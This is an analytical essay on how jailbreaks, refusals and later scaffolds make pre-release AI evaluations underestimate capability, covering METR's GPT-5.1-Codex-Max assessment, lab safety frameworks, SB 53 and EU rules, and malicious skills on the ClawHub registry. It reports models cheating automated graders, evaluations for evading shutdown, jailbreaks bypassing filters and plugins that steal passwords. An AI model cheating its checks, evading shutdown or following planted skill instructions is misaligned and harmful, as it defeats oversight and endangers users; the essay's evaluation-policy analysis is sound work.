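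How many people can use an AI capability can matter more than how advanced the best agent is. Suppose 100 vetted organisations can use a model that finds serious flaws in banking software, and a jailbreak then gives the same ability to a million people. Banks would be in far more danger, even though the best agent had not improved.

### When refusals hide ability from testers

The distinction is harder to apply when outsiders have never seen the ability in question. If a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Suppose an outside evaluator gives Fable 5 a set of 100 hacking tasks, and the filter blocks 60 of them. Fable 5 solves 30 of the 40 that remain, and Opus 4.8 solves 10 of the 60 blocked tasks, for a score of 40%. If Fable 5 could have solved 50 of the blocked tasks, its real score is 80%. A jailbreak would then seem to double the model's ability, although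 the model hadn't changed.

Fable 5 notifies users when this happens, so a careful evaluator could set those 60 tasks aside, but they still wouldn't know what the model could do on them.

Refusals can hide even more capability in agents, because one refusal can end a long job. A model that refuses 5% of steps at random will get through a 20-step job without a refusal only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). An evaluator who counts only finished jobs could mistake many of those refusals for inability.

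Jailbreakers would be the first to discover a capability, rather than a way of reaching it, only if the developer had missed it, which could happen if a lab tested only the version that refuses. Developers can avoid this mistake by testing with safeguards off, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. The Fable 5 dispute is not an example of jailbreakers finding a capability first, because Anthropic was already offering the underlying model's ability to partners as Mythos 5. The jailbreak collections from 2023 are not examples either.

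### Copying workflows and closing jailbreaks

Flowers lists five ways firms respond to outlaw users: they monitor them, attack them, adapt their inventions, influence what they work on, or absorb them into the firm. AI labs monitor forums, use bounties to direct jailbreakers towards particular risks, and hire some of them. They seldom adapt jailbreaks for customers, although they do this with useful scaffold features.

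Anthropic took four or five months to turn Huntley's public script into a public plugin. It responded to Amazon's finding within 18 days of the government's order by adding a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That speed is unlikely to be typical, because Anthropic couldn't offer its two newest models until it had satisfied the government. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter aimed at one technique. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer at present.

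Huntley's idea gave Claude Code's customers a new way to work. But Amazon's finding made Fable 5 slightly less useful to people who had never tried to jailbreak anything, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Jailbreakers could occasionally persuade a lab to relax a refusal by showing that it mainly obstructs legitimate work, much as Sony gave PSP owners a browser. Anthropic says it will keep refining its filters to block fewer harmless requests. But user demand is unlikely to persuade any lab to offer help with biological weapons.

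A jailbreak can also slow the spread of capabilities. Amazon's finding, which came from a large company rather than hobbyists, led to the withdrawal of two leading models for more than two weeks. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). If governments keep responding this way, people who find jailbreaks will have some influence over when the public gets new models, even if they never make one more capable.

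## What pre-release evaluations can say about later scaffolds

Before a lab releases a model, it tests whether the model can do dangerous things, such as break into a well-defended network. Refusals can hide a model's abilities, but testers can prevent this by switching off the safeguards. Scaffolds are a harder problem, because the best scaffold for a new model may not exist until months after its release.

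A pre-release evaluation score is a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model solves 45 of 100 hacking tasks with a particular scaffold, set of tools and budget, it can do at least those 45, and a later scaffold may let it solve some of the others. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's safety framework treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound. Starace notes that METR interprets its own time horizons the same way.

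A score can also be too high. The model may have seen the answers in training or cheated, for instance by passing the automated grader without doing the task. Testers have to remove those successes before they can treat the remaining score as a lower bound.

### How far tests have fallen short

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives an early estimate of the elicitation gap. It tested 17 models in one deliberately simple scaffold, with a command line, a Python tool, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in this scaffold, compared with 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

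Another team produced the higher score with its own settings, so that 29-point gap is not a controlled estimate. Scaffolds at the top of the rankings also tended to use more computation, retry failed tasks, and use separate prompts for finding a bug and writing tests. The simple scaffold did none of this. An evaluator who stopped at 33% would have badly underestimated what the public could get from the model, but a few weeks of tuning would probably have closed much of the gap.

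Pimpale and colleagues then forecast how both kinds of score would rise. They used a straight line to predict a model's Elo rating, which is based on people's choices between two models' answers, from its release date. They then used an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from the rating. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from the simple scaffold, while the high-elicitation forecast added the best public results. For January 2026, they predicted 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high. They expected scores to reach 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low, so by their estimates good elicitation raised scores as much as nearly two years of progress in models.

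The gap was much smaller on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where the forecasts for January 2026 were 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because far fewer people had tried to score well on it. If so, a small measured gap is little reassurance, because people may not have tried hard to find a better scaffold.

Their forecasts are based on few frontier models and do not account for models trained to reason at length, so the dates are rough. The 95% interval for when the high forecast reaches 90% runs from October 2025 to September 2027. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an average of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. That is much closer to the high forecast, although some models had probably seen parts of the benchmark in training by then.

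Gringras and Salahshoor studied a different delay, between the models academics test and the best ones available. They used a language model to identify and read 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and could analyse the full text of 4,766. For each paper, they compared the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

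The 10.45-point gap is probably too high. Most papers don't say when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. If many of these tests happened earlier, the audit compared them with models that did not yet exist. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, though researchers who report dates may also be more careful about choosing models.

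The index gap also compares models, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of scaffolds. The audit found that few papers describe elicitation. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models report whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor multiply several handicaps to show how they might combine, which leaves about 12% of the capability of a well-equipped frontier system. That number is only an illustration, partly because the factor for scaffolds also includes a change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the older 3.5 Sonnet.

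Academic papers are unlikely to give early warning that a new scaffold has made a released model dangerous, because most test older models and many leave out settings that readers need to know. If anyone notices in time, it will probably be the lab or a specialist evaluator.

### How METR allowed for better scaffolds

METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a specialist evaluator can consider later improvements. METR assessed whether this model, or one OpenAI might build in the next six months, could speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on its own by acquiring money and computers and evading shutdown. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

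METR first tried to ensure that its own scaffold wasn't limiting the model's performance. Starace reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the scaffold for two of the models in its original time-horizon study, and less on the others. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million.

METR also tried two other scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and a simple one that compressed long histories. Both seemed to do worse than METR's main scaffold, and the time horizon in Codex was below an hour. METR couldn't run them on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it gave no reason to raise the estimate. When evaluators test several scaffolds and keep the best score, luck makes that score slightly too high, though in a safety test it is better to overestimate capabilities than to underestimate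 them.

METR couldn't know whether OpenAI had a better method that it hadn't shared, so it asked OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR relied on this answer without verifying it. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

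METR also tested how its scoring choices affected the time horizon. It had counted 14 runs as failures because the model cheated. Counting successful cheating as success would have raised the time horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes, and removing seven faulty tasks instead would have raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Both changes together would have raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes.

Finally, METR extrapolated. It resampled its data many times, each time calculating a time horizon for this model and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past few years. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, then projected each result forward to April 2026. Only 2.5% of the projections exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes. METR adopted a more cautious limit of 20 hours and judged that even a time horizon that long would be too short for either danger, partly because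 agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on its tasks.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, so a new scaffold for it would have to multiply that by more than 7.4 to pass 20 hours and leave the range that METR had considered. But METR needed most of that margin for new models. If a new model reached 13 hours 25 minutes, a scaffold that increased its time horizon by half would take it past 20 hours. The past trend presumably includes some gradual improvement in METR's scaffolds, but it can't be used to predict a sudden jump, and METR warns that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

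METR also had little time. It first received a version of the model on 4 November. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. Two days later, METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report. People who build scaffolds after a release can spend months on the same model.

### What the labs' frameworks require

The leading labs publish frameworks that describe when they test for dangerous abilities and what they do about the results. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind, is the clearest of the three on scaffolds. Google aims to use suitable scaffolding and extra computation in its tests to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". Google DeepMind had already included scaffolding in version 2.0, from February 2025.

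OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) aims to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" during development and before deployment. It combines tests that OpenAI can run often with occasional deeper ones that check their results. Its highest threshold for hacking, called Critical, refers to a model with tools, so testing the model without tools couldn't show whether a system had reached it.

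Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises significant effort to investigate the case that a model is dangerous, but doesn't prescribe a method of elicitation. The first version, from 2023, set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and called for a sixfold buffer before a danger threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both with a general requirement to match the effort expected of attackers, because specific methods could become outdated and the science was too immature to justify a precise buffer.

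Google also says that outsiders may put significantly more effort into eliciting a capability than Google puts into assessing the risk, so its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try harder than it does. For its most serious risks, Google sets an alert threshold to warn that a model could reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. This threshold is effectively a safety margin, and Google can adjust it if progress speeds up.

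None of this helps if the lab doesn't test again in time. Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It assesses a later version if that version is materially more capable and the increase could undermine the original case for safety. An outsider's scaffold wouldn't trigger that rule because it doesn't create a new version of the model. Google also says it monitors models after release and may test more often if its safety buffer looks inadequate, but it sets no fixed deadline for doing so.

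Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule, publishing a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. Between reports, it must analyse any newly released model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and it must analyse some internal models within 30 days. Neither of these interim requirements explicitly covers better scaffolds for an existing model.

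The regular report could still cover such a scaffold, but with a delay. A report can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may appear six months later. A scaffold released just after the first report's cut-off date could therefore go about seven months without a public analysis. Anthropic can act sooner if it notices the scaffold.

OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking. OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might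 reach that level. Further testing raised the estimate in this case too, but OpenAI found the problem itself before releasing the model.

### How long a margin lasts

The frameworks give more guidance on having a margin than on how large it should be. Whether a margin is enough depends on how much scaffolds improve and how soon the lab tests again.

In an invented example, a lab decides that a model becomes dangerous if it can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The model scores 45% in the lab's best scaffold, which leaves a margin *m* of 15 points. Soon after release, an outsider publishes a scaffold that adds *J* points. Smaller improvements then add *r* points a month. After *t* months, the model is still below the threshold if

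*J* + *rt* < *m*

The lab must therefore test again within (*m* − *J*)/*r* months. The table gives that limit for several rates of improvement.

| Immediate gain from an outside scaffold | 1 more point a month | 2 more points a month | 3 more points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 7.5 months | 5 months |
| 5 points | 10 months | 5 months | 3.3 months |
| 10 points | 5 months | 2.5 months | 1.7 months |
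| 15 points or more | No safe interval | No safe interval | No safe interval |

In the nine cases where the immediate gain is 10 points or less, testing every three months is often enough in seven, and testing every six months is often enough in only three. If the lab needs another month to finish the test and restrict access, testing every three months is often enough in six.

The bottom row would apply if the lab had used a scaffold as simple as the one in Pimpale and colleagues' study and outsiders then gained the other 29 points. Re-testing, however frequent, could not make up for elicitation that poor. Most of the controlled comparisons of finished coding scaffolds found gaps of only a few points, which would leave the lab several months.

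A 15-point margin may also be smaller than it looks. With 100 tasks, a score of 45% has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 10 points, so the true figure could be as high as 55%. That would leave a margin of only 5 points, which improvements of 2 points a month would use up in two and a half months. A cautious lab would measure its margin from the top of the interval, or use more tasks to narrow it.

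Even a very simple scaffold can use up part of the margin by trying again. Suppose two identical runs have different outcomes on 13% of tasks, as Liu and Han found for hard coding tasks. The share of tasks solved at least once in two runs is then the average score plus half of 13%, which here raises 45% to 51.5%. A hacker can often tell whether an attack has worked, and so could gain these 6.5 points from a second attempt. The lab should count this gain before release, since anyone can write a loop that tries twice.

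The values of *J* and *r* are the weakest part of any such calculation. A lab can estimate *J* by giving several teams the same model and comparing their scaffolds, and can estimate *r* by testing old models in new scaffolds. But past gains may not predict the gains from a new kind of scaffold, and a points total doesn't show whether the newly solved tasks are the dangerous ones.

### A trigger that doesn't move

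Some rules require a new test after a certain increase in training compute rather than after a certain time. For example, Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for more efficient training methods. This makes sense for a lab that is scaling up its models, but a rule based only on compute would not require a new test when an outsider builds a scaffold for an existing model.

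Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to the hacking score in the example. A fourfold increase adds about 6 points, so the rule would require a new test at roughly 51%, well before the model reached the 60% threshold. If an outsider instead publishes a scaffold that adds 16 points to the existing model's score, the score rises to 61%, but the rule requires no test because training compute hasn't increased. Adding 16 points through training alone would take about a 40-fold increase in compute.

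Under its 2024 rule, Anthropic also had to test a model again once six months of improvements made after training had accumulated. If the lab counted outsiders' scaffolds among those improvements, it would eventually have tested again, but perhaps months too late. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months because its teams were spending too much effort on frequent tests and too little on thorough tests and better methods. Testing more often could therefore make each test worse.

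To reduce that cost, a lab could run popular new scaffolds each month on ordinary programming problems that require similar skills, and repeat the test for dangerous capabilities only if one of them beat the lab's own scaffold by, say, 5 points. Google already uses lighter tests to help decide whether a new version of a model needs a full assessment, and could use them for new scaffolds too. This method would miss a scaffold that improved hacking but not ordinary programming, so the lab would still need to run some tests for dangerous capabilities on a fixed schedule.

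### Hosted models and published weights

A re-test is most useful if the lab can act on the result. When people use a model on the lab's own servers, the lab can block certain requests, restrict some abilities to approved customers or withdraw the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed that a lab can withdraw even its newest models within days, although Anthropic was responding to a government order, not a re-test.

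After a lab publishes a model's weights, it can stop distributing them and warn people, but anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model, put it in any scaffold and train it further. The safety margin in a pre-release evaluation therefore has to last as long as the model is useful to an attacker, not just until the next test.

Suppose the model in the earlier example gains 5 points immediately and another point each month. A hosted model would cross the threshold after 10 months, and a lab that tested it every three months would have several chances to predict this. If the same model's weights were public, the lab could use the later tests only to learn that the model was about to become dangerous. To stay below 60% for two years, the model would need a margin of more than 5 + 24 = 29 points, so the lab could publish the weights only if the model scored below 31% before release.

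That calculation is crude, because improvement may slow once people have found the easy gains, or speed up if they retrain the model. The threshold may also matter less in two years if many other models have the same ability and the people who defend networks have adapted. Google considers what other public models can already do, and its framework allows it to publish weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Pointing to other public models is a reasonable argument for releasing a model well behind the frontier. It is much weaker for the first model with a dangerous ability, because no comparable model is available yet.

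Hosted access isn't fully reversible either. Restricting a model won't undo an attack already carried out with it, and someone might steal the weights. Still, a lab that is unsure about future scaffolds can learn a lot by hosting a model before publishing its weights. If outsiders work on it for six months and their best scaffold raises its score by only 3 points, the case for publishing is stronger. The trial wouldn't show what people could do by retraining the model, so the lab would have to test that itself.

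### Whether in-house testing already finds most of it

Labs can reply that they already look for the gains outsiders would find. They have the model first, can switch off its safeguards, and employ people who know how it was trained. They also have a commercial reason to build good scaffolds, at least for skills that customers pay for. On this view, the difference between 33% and 62.2% arose because testers deliberately kept elicitation simple, and a serious pre-release test would leave outsiders much less to find.

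The evidence from coding supports this fairly well. METR's main scaffold did better than Codex when both used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and most finished scaffolds score about the same on the same model. If several competent teams working separately score within a few points of one another, another team probably won't gain 20 more points. The Astra case also suggests that a lab that keeps testing can correct its own first estimate.

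But competent testers do sometimes miss large gains from better scaffolds or settings, as they did with Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench and GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Neither was a lab's pre-release safety test, and in both cases the improvement came from the lab that made the model. These cases show that a test can easily underestimate a model, but not that hobbyists will usually build better scaffolds than labs.

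The reply is also less convincing for work such as fraud, which some outsiders know much better than a lab's testers do. Google's framework makes a similar distinction between AI research and other fields.

Labs could test their claim. A lab would record a model's score on a private set of tasks before release, then run the same model on the same tasks in the best public scaffolds three, six and twelve months later, with the same limits on computation. If the later scores rarely rose by more than a few points, a modest margin would be enough. If they often rose by 15 points, the lab would need a larger margin or better elicitation. It should publish results for hacking and biology separately from those for coding, because small increases in coding scores could otherwise hide large ones in the areas where a mistake would do the most harm.

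## Rules that address only model developers

Labs mostly decide for themselves whether to re-test a released model when a better scaffold appears, but governments have begun to add rules. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on advanced models, and a US executive order of June 2026 set up government access to some models before release. Almost all the duties fall on the company that trains the model, so if someone else's scaffold makes the model much more capable, these rules may not require anyone to respond.

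### Whom each law binds

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Among developers of these models, those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must write and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

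In the definition Goodwin (2025) quotes, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law has no category for a person who writes software around someone else's model.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone slightly further by also covering models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California Assembly analysis, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Legislators removed models below the compute threshold from SB 53 before it passed, another Assembly analysis shows. According to the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day need further legislation, but this warning does not extend to scaffolds.

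New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state. Amendments signed in March 2026 use revenue instead of compute to decide which developers count as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator can write and enforce detailed rules. The Act does not regulate ordinary users, or businesses that use AI, as a separate class, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

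The EU's AI Act separates models from the systems that people build with them. Companies that provide general-purpose models must document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet these requirements. Signatories agree to test models with scaffolds and tools like those that attackers and ordinary users would have, and to revisit their risk assessment if new tools materially change what the model can do. The Code recognizes scaffolds more clearly than any of the other rules in this section, but it still makes the model's provider responsible for the work. Meta refused to sign it, PPC Land reported.

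According to PPC Land, someone who builds a product on another company's model takes on the Act's duties for AI systems, while the model's provider keeps the duties for the model. A scaffold's author could therefore have duties in Europe, but a hobbyist seldom will, because the Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules.

The executive order uses no compute threshold. It tells officials to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, as PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported, and the order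 disclaims mandatory licensing.

A test of ability can in principle reflect a scaffold's effect, since the same model might fall below the level in a bare loop and above it with a better scaffold. But the government tests before release, so it can only use scaffolds that exist by then. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't check whether it chose good scaffolds.

### Why a scaffold adds nothing to the count

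Under SB 53, a scaffold's author stays outside the compute threshold for the following reasons:

1. The law adds up the computation used to train the model and the computation used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to it.
2. A scaffold changes none of the model's weights, so it adds zero to that total.
3. The model stays on whichever side of 10^26 it was on before.
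4. The scaffold's author has not trained a model, and so is not a frontier developer.

Suppose a lab trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a volunteer's scaffold then doubles its score on a set of hacking tasks. The scaffold doesn't change the training total, so the law covers neither the model nor the volunteer. If the lab had used 3 × 10^26 operations, the law would have covered the model from the start, and the scaffold would have added no duties for anyone.

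Running the scaffold takes computation, but none of it is training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a billion tokens take about 2 × 10^20 operations. Even if those operations counted toward the threshold, they would be about two millionths of it.

The European Commission (2025) published guidelines in July 2025 on who counts as a provider. Its *General FAQ* says that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. According to Freshfields, a modifier who can't estimate the original figure uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Scaffolding uses no training compute, so it falls below all of these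 thresholds.

The two approaches can give different results for fine-tuning. If someone takes an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and trains it further with 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over California's threshold. The added training is only 22% of the original, so the same person stays below the EU's threshold. Few volunteers could afford either amount of compute. Freshfields notes that if a group of volunteers did train a model together, the group's coordinator would usually be the provider in the EU.

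Oddly, a lab that trains its model to work better in a loop adds to the model's total, but an outsider who gets an equal gain by rewriting the loop does not.

### Capable models below the threshold

A compute threshold can also miss capable models. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) passed on a clarification that this figure includes the later stages of training, so it seems to cover roughly the same computation as SB 53's threshold.

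Anthropic may still be covered by the law, because a company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer. "Most" leaves room for larger models, and a commenter on that post thought Mythos and Fable probably used more. But SB 53 requires a report only for each new *frontier* model, so a model below 10^26 needs none, however capable it is.

Kaplan attributes the efficiency to better algorithms. Reinforcement learning also raises a model's abilities without improving its pretraining loss, a measure of how well it predicts text after the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capabilities index.

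A fixed threshold will therefore miss more models over time. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* favours the law but makes the same criticism. It says that algorithms often become twice as efficient every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations today would need 1.25 × 10^25 in four years.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department says it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Coverage is easier to predict with a compute threshold than with one based on abilities, because developers can plan how much compute to use but can't know a model's abilities until someone has trained it and tried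 it in a good scaffold. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including the finished model's abilities, and to have independent evaluators check inside the labs. That would cover efficient models, but a company near the threshold could then avoid some duties by testing with a poor scaffold.

The review also covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers. It could lower the threshold, but duties for registries or scaffold builders are outside its scope.

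### One attack, four parties

Suppose a volunteer publishes a free scaffold that lets a model explore a computer network for hours. A public registry hosts a plugin for the scaffold that finds weak passwords. A user combines the two with a lab's hosted model, breaks into a hospital's computers and stops its appointments for a week, at a cost of $20 million. Nobody is hurt. The lab is large, and its model is above both compute thresholds.

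| Party | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Safety plan and model reports; probably no incident report | Testing and risk reduction; probably an incident report |
| Volunteer | Nothing | Probably nothing, if the scaffold is open source and not high-risk |
| Registry | Nothing | Nothing under the AI Act for hosting a plugin; other law requires hosts to handle notices of illegal content |
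| User | Nothing | Nothing specific to general-purpose models |

The user has plainly committed a crime everywhere, even without an AI law. The June 2026 order also directs the US Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting computer crimes committed with AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The hospital could try suing the volunteer or the registry for negligence, but it would have to show that they should have foreseen the attack, and few volunteers could pay $20 million.

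The lab has the most duties, yet it may have done nothing wrong. If it tested the model before the scaffold existed, its published report could be accurate and still describe a weaker agent than the one that attacked the hospital. The lab can cut off the user's account, but not if the user runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

Now suppose a hospital clerk unknowingly installs a malicious plugin, advertised as a tool for summarising videos, that steals the clerk's passwords. The plugin's author is the criminal, but may be anonymous and abroad. Of the four parties, only the registry could easily have removed the plugin, and none of the four sets of rules on advanced models requires it to check for malicious plugins.

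### What auditors found on ClawHub

The second version of the case has happened many times. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, reports that ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry of skills, began without signatures to prove who made a skill, checks on the other software a skill required, or automated scanning.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that Koi Security examined 2,857 ClawHub skills in early 2026 and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was actually Atomic Stealer, which steals information from Apple computers. Some had ordinary names such as "youtube-summarize-pro". ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills between 27 January and 1 February.

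The danger in these attacks came from instructions and programs that strangers supplied, so even perfect testing by the lab before the model's release would not have prevented them. The attacks also did not require an especially capable model.

It is much less clear how common bad skills are. *ClawdPwned* checked 2,556 skills and judged 49 likely to be malicious. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) collected an Nvidia scanner's results for a much larger set. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three other scanners.

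| Source | Skills checked | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | Likely malicious | 1.9% |
| Koi Security | 2,857 | Malicious | 11.9% |
| *SoK* | – | Malicious | 36.8% |
| Xiong and Zhang | 61,990 | Flagged by at least one of three scanners | 39.0% |
| *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* | 84,560 | Scanner advised against installing | Up to 45.8% |

Much of the spread comes from what each source counted. In Xiong and Zhang's data, a scanner based on a language model labeled 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious. The 36.8% figure is harder to explain, and looks too high to be a rate of outright malice when compared with the two smaller audits.

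The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Of the 24,148 skills flagged by at least one scanner, only 446 were flagged by all three. To check them, two people with experience in software security reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved human attention, which is a broader category than malware. After weighting, the language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills they flagged, VirusTotal 25%, and the scanner that examines code without running it 22%. The reviewers also flagged about 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed.

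The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry. They are still a reason not to rely on a scanner's badge.

Other users provide little protection. The registry grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days, and 78% of those had no stars and no comments. About 85% of the skills that Xiong and Zhang could read showed signs of requesting a sensitive power, such as running commands or using the network. These requests are often legitimate, because skills often need such powers to be useful.

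Although no law required it, OpenClaw's maintainers arranged for VirusTotal to scan every published skill and rescan it daily, while warning that this was "not a silver bullet". OpenSourceMalware, which found 37 skills from a single account, describes a campaign in which attackers adapted by keeping the harmful program on outside websites, where ClawHub could do little about it. Unit 42's *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* also found malicious skills that had got past the automated scanners.

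### Whether to bind developers alone

Regulators can track a few frontier labs far more easily than tens of thousands of people who write skills. The labs also hold much of the expertise, and SB 53 relies on it by letting companies design their own safety practices while giving officials ways to check them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a way of gathering evidence while the technology changes. A lab that hosts its model can also act once to restrict every scaffold that uses it.

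In coding, where competent scaffolds perform about equally well, a rule that reaches the model also reaches most of what matters.

Duties on volunteers could easily do more harm than good. In the earlier example, a programmer builds a scaffold in a weekend, and publishing it costs $100 of time and brings back help worth $200. If the law also required a risk assessment that took $150 of time, publishing would cost more than it returned. The programmer would still build the scaffold but keep it private, so the law would not prevent the capability, and researchers and labs could not examine the code.

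One argument against binding only developers is that they can't recall open weights if a new scaffold makes the model more dangerous a year later. A hosted model can also gain abilities after release without triggering any requirement in SB 53. The rules on frontier models don't cover registries, although ClawHub shows that registries can spread harm that has little to do with how capable the model is.

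These are good objections, but none justifies regulating hobbyists who publish code. The first two are reasons for developers to test more carefully before publishing weights and to keep testing hosted models after release. The third is a reason to impose duties on large registries, which are few enough to supervise and can remove a skill for everyone.

### Possible additions

A law could require large developers to re-test their models on a fixed schedule, and sooner if an outside scaffold clearly beats their own on a public benchmark. Developers could already do this voluntarily. Outsiders could verify that a scaffold had beaten the developer's, and the developer would pay for the re-test. Someone could trigger a re-test with a scaffold that only works on one benchmark, so the first step should be a quick check on other tasks. This requirement seems the most useful change for hosted models,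 and the EU's Code already moves in this direction.

California's latest proposals focus on an earlier stage. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Newsom promoted a "kill switch" to halt dangerous releases. Such a power would not help with a scaffold that appears six months after a model's release unless it also covered models already on sale.

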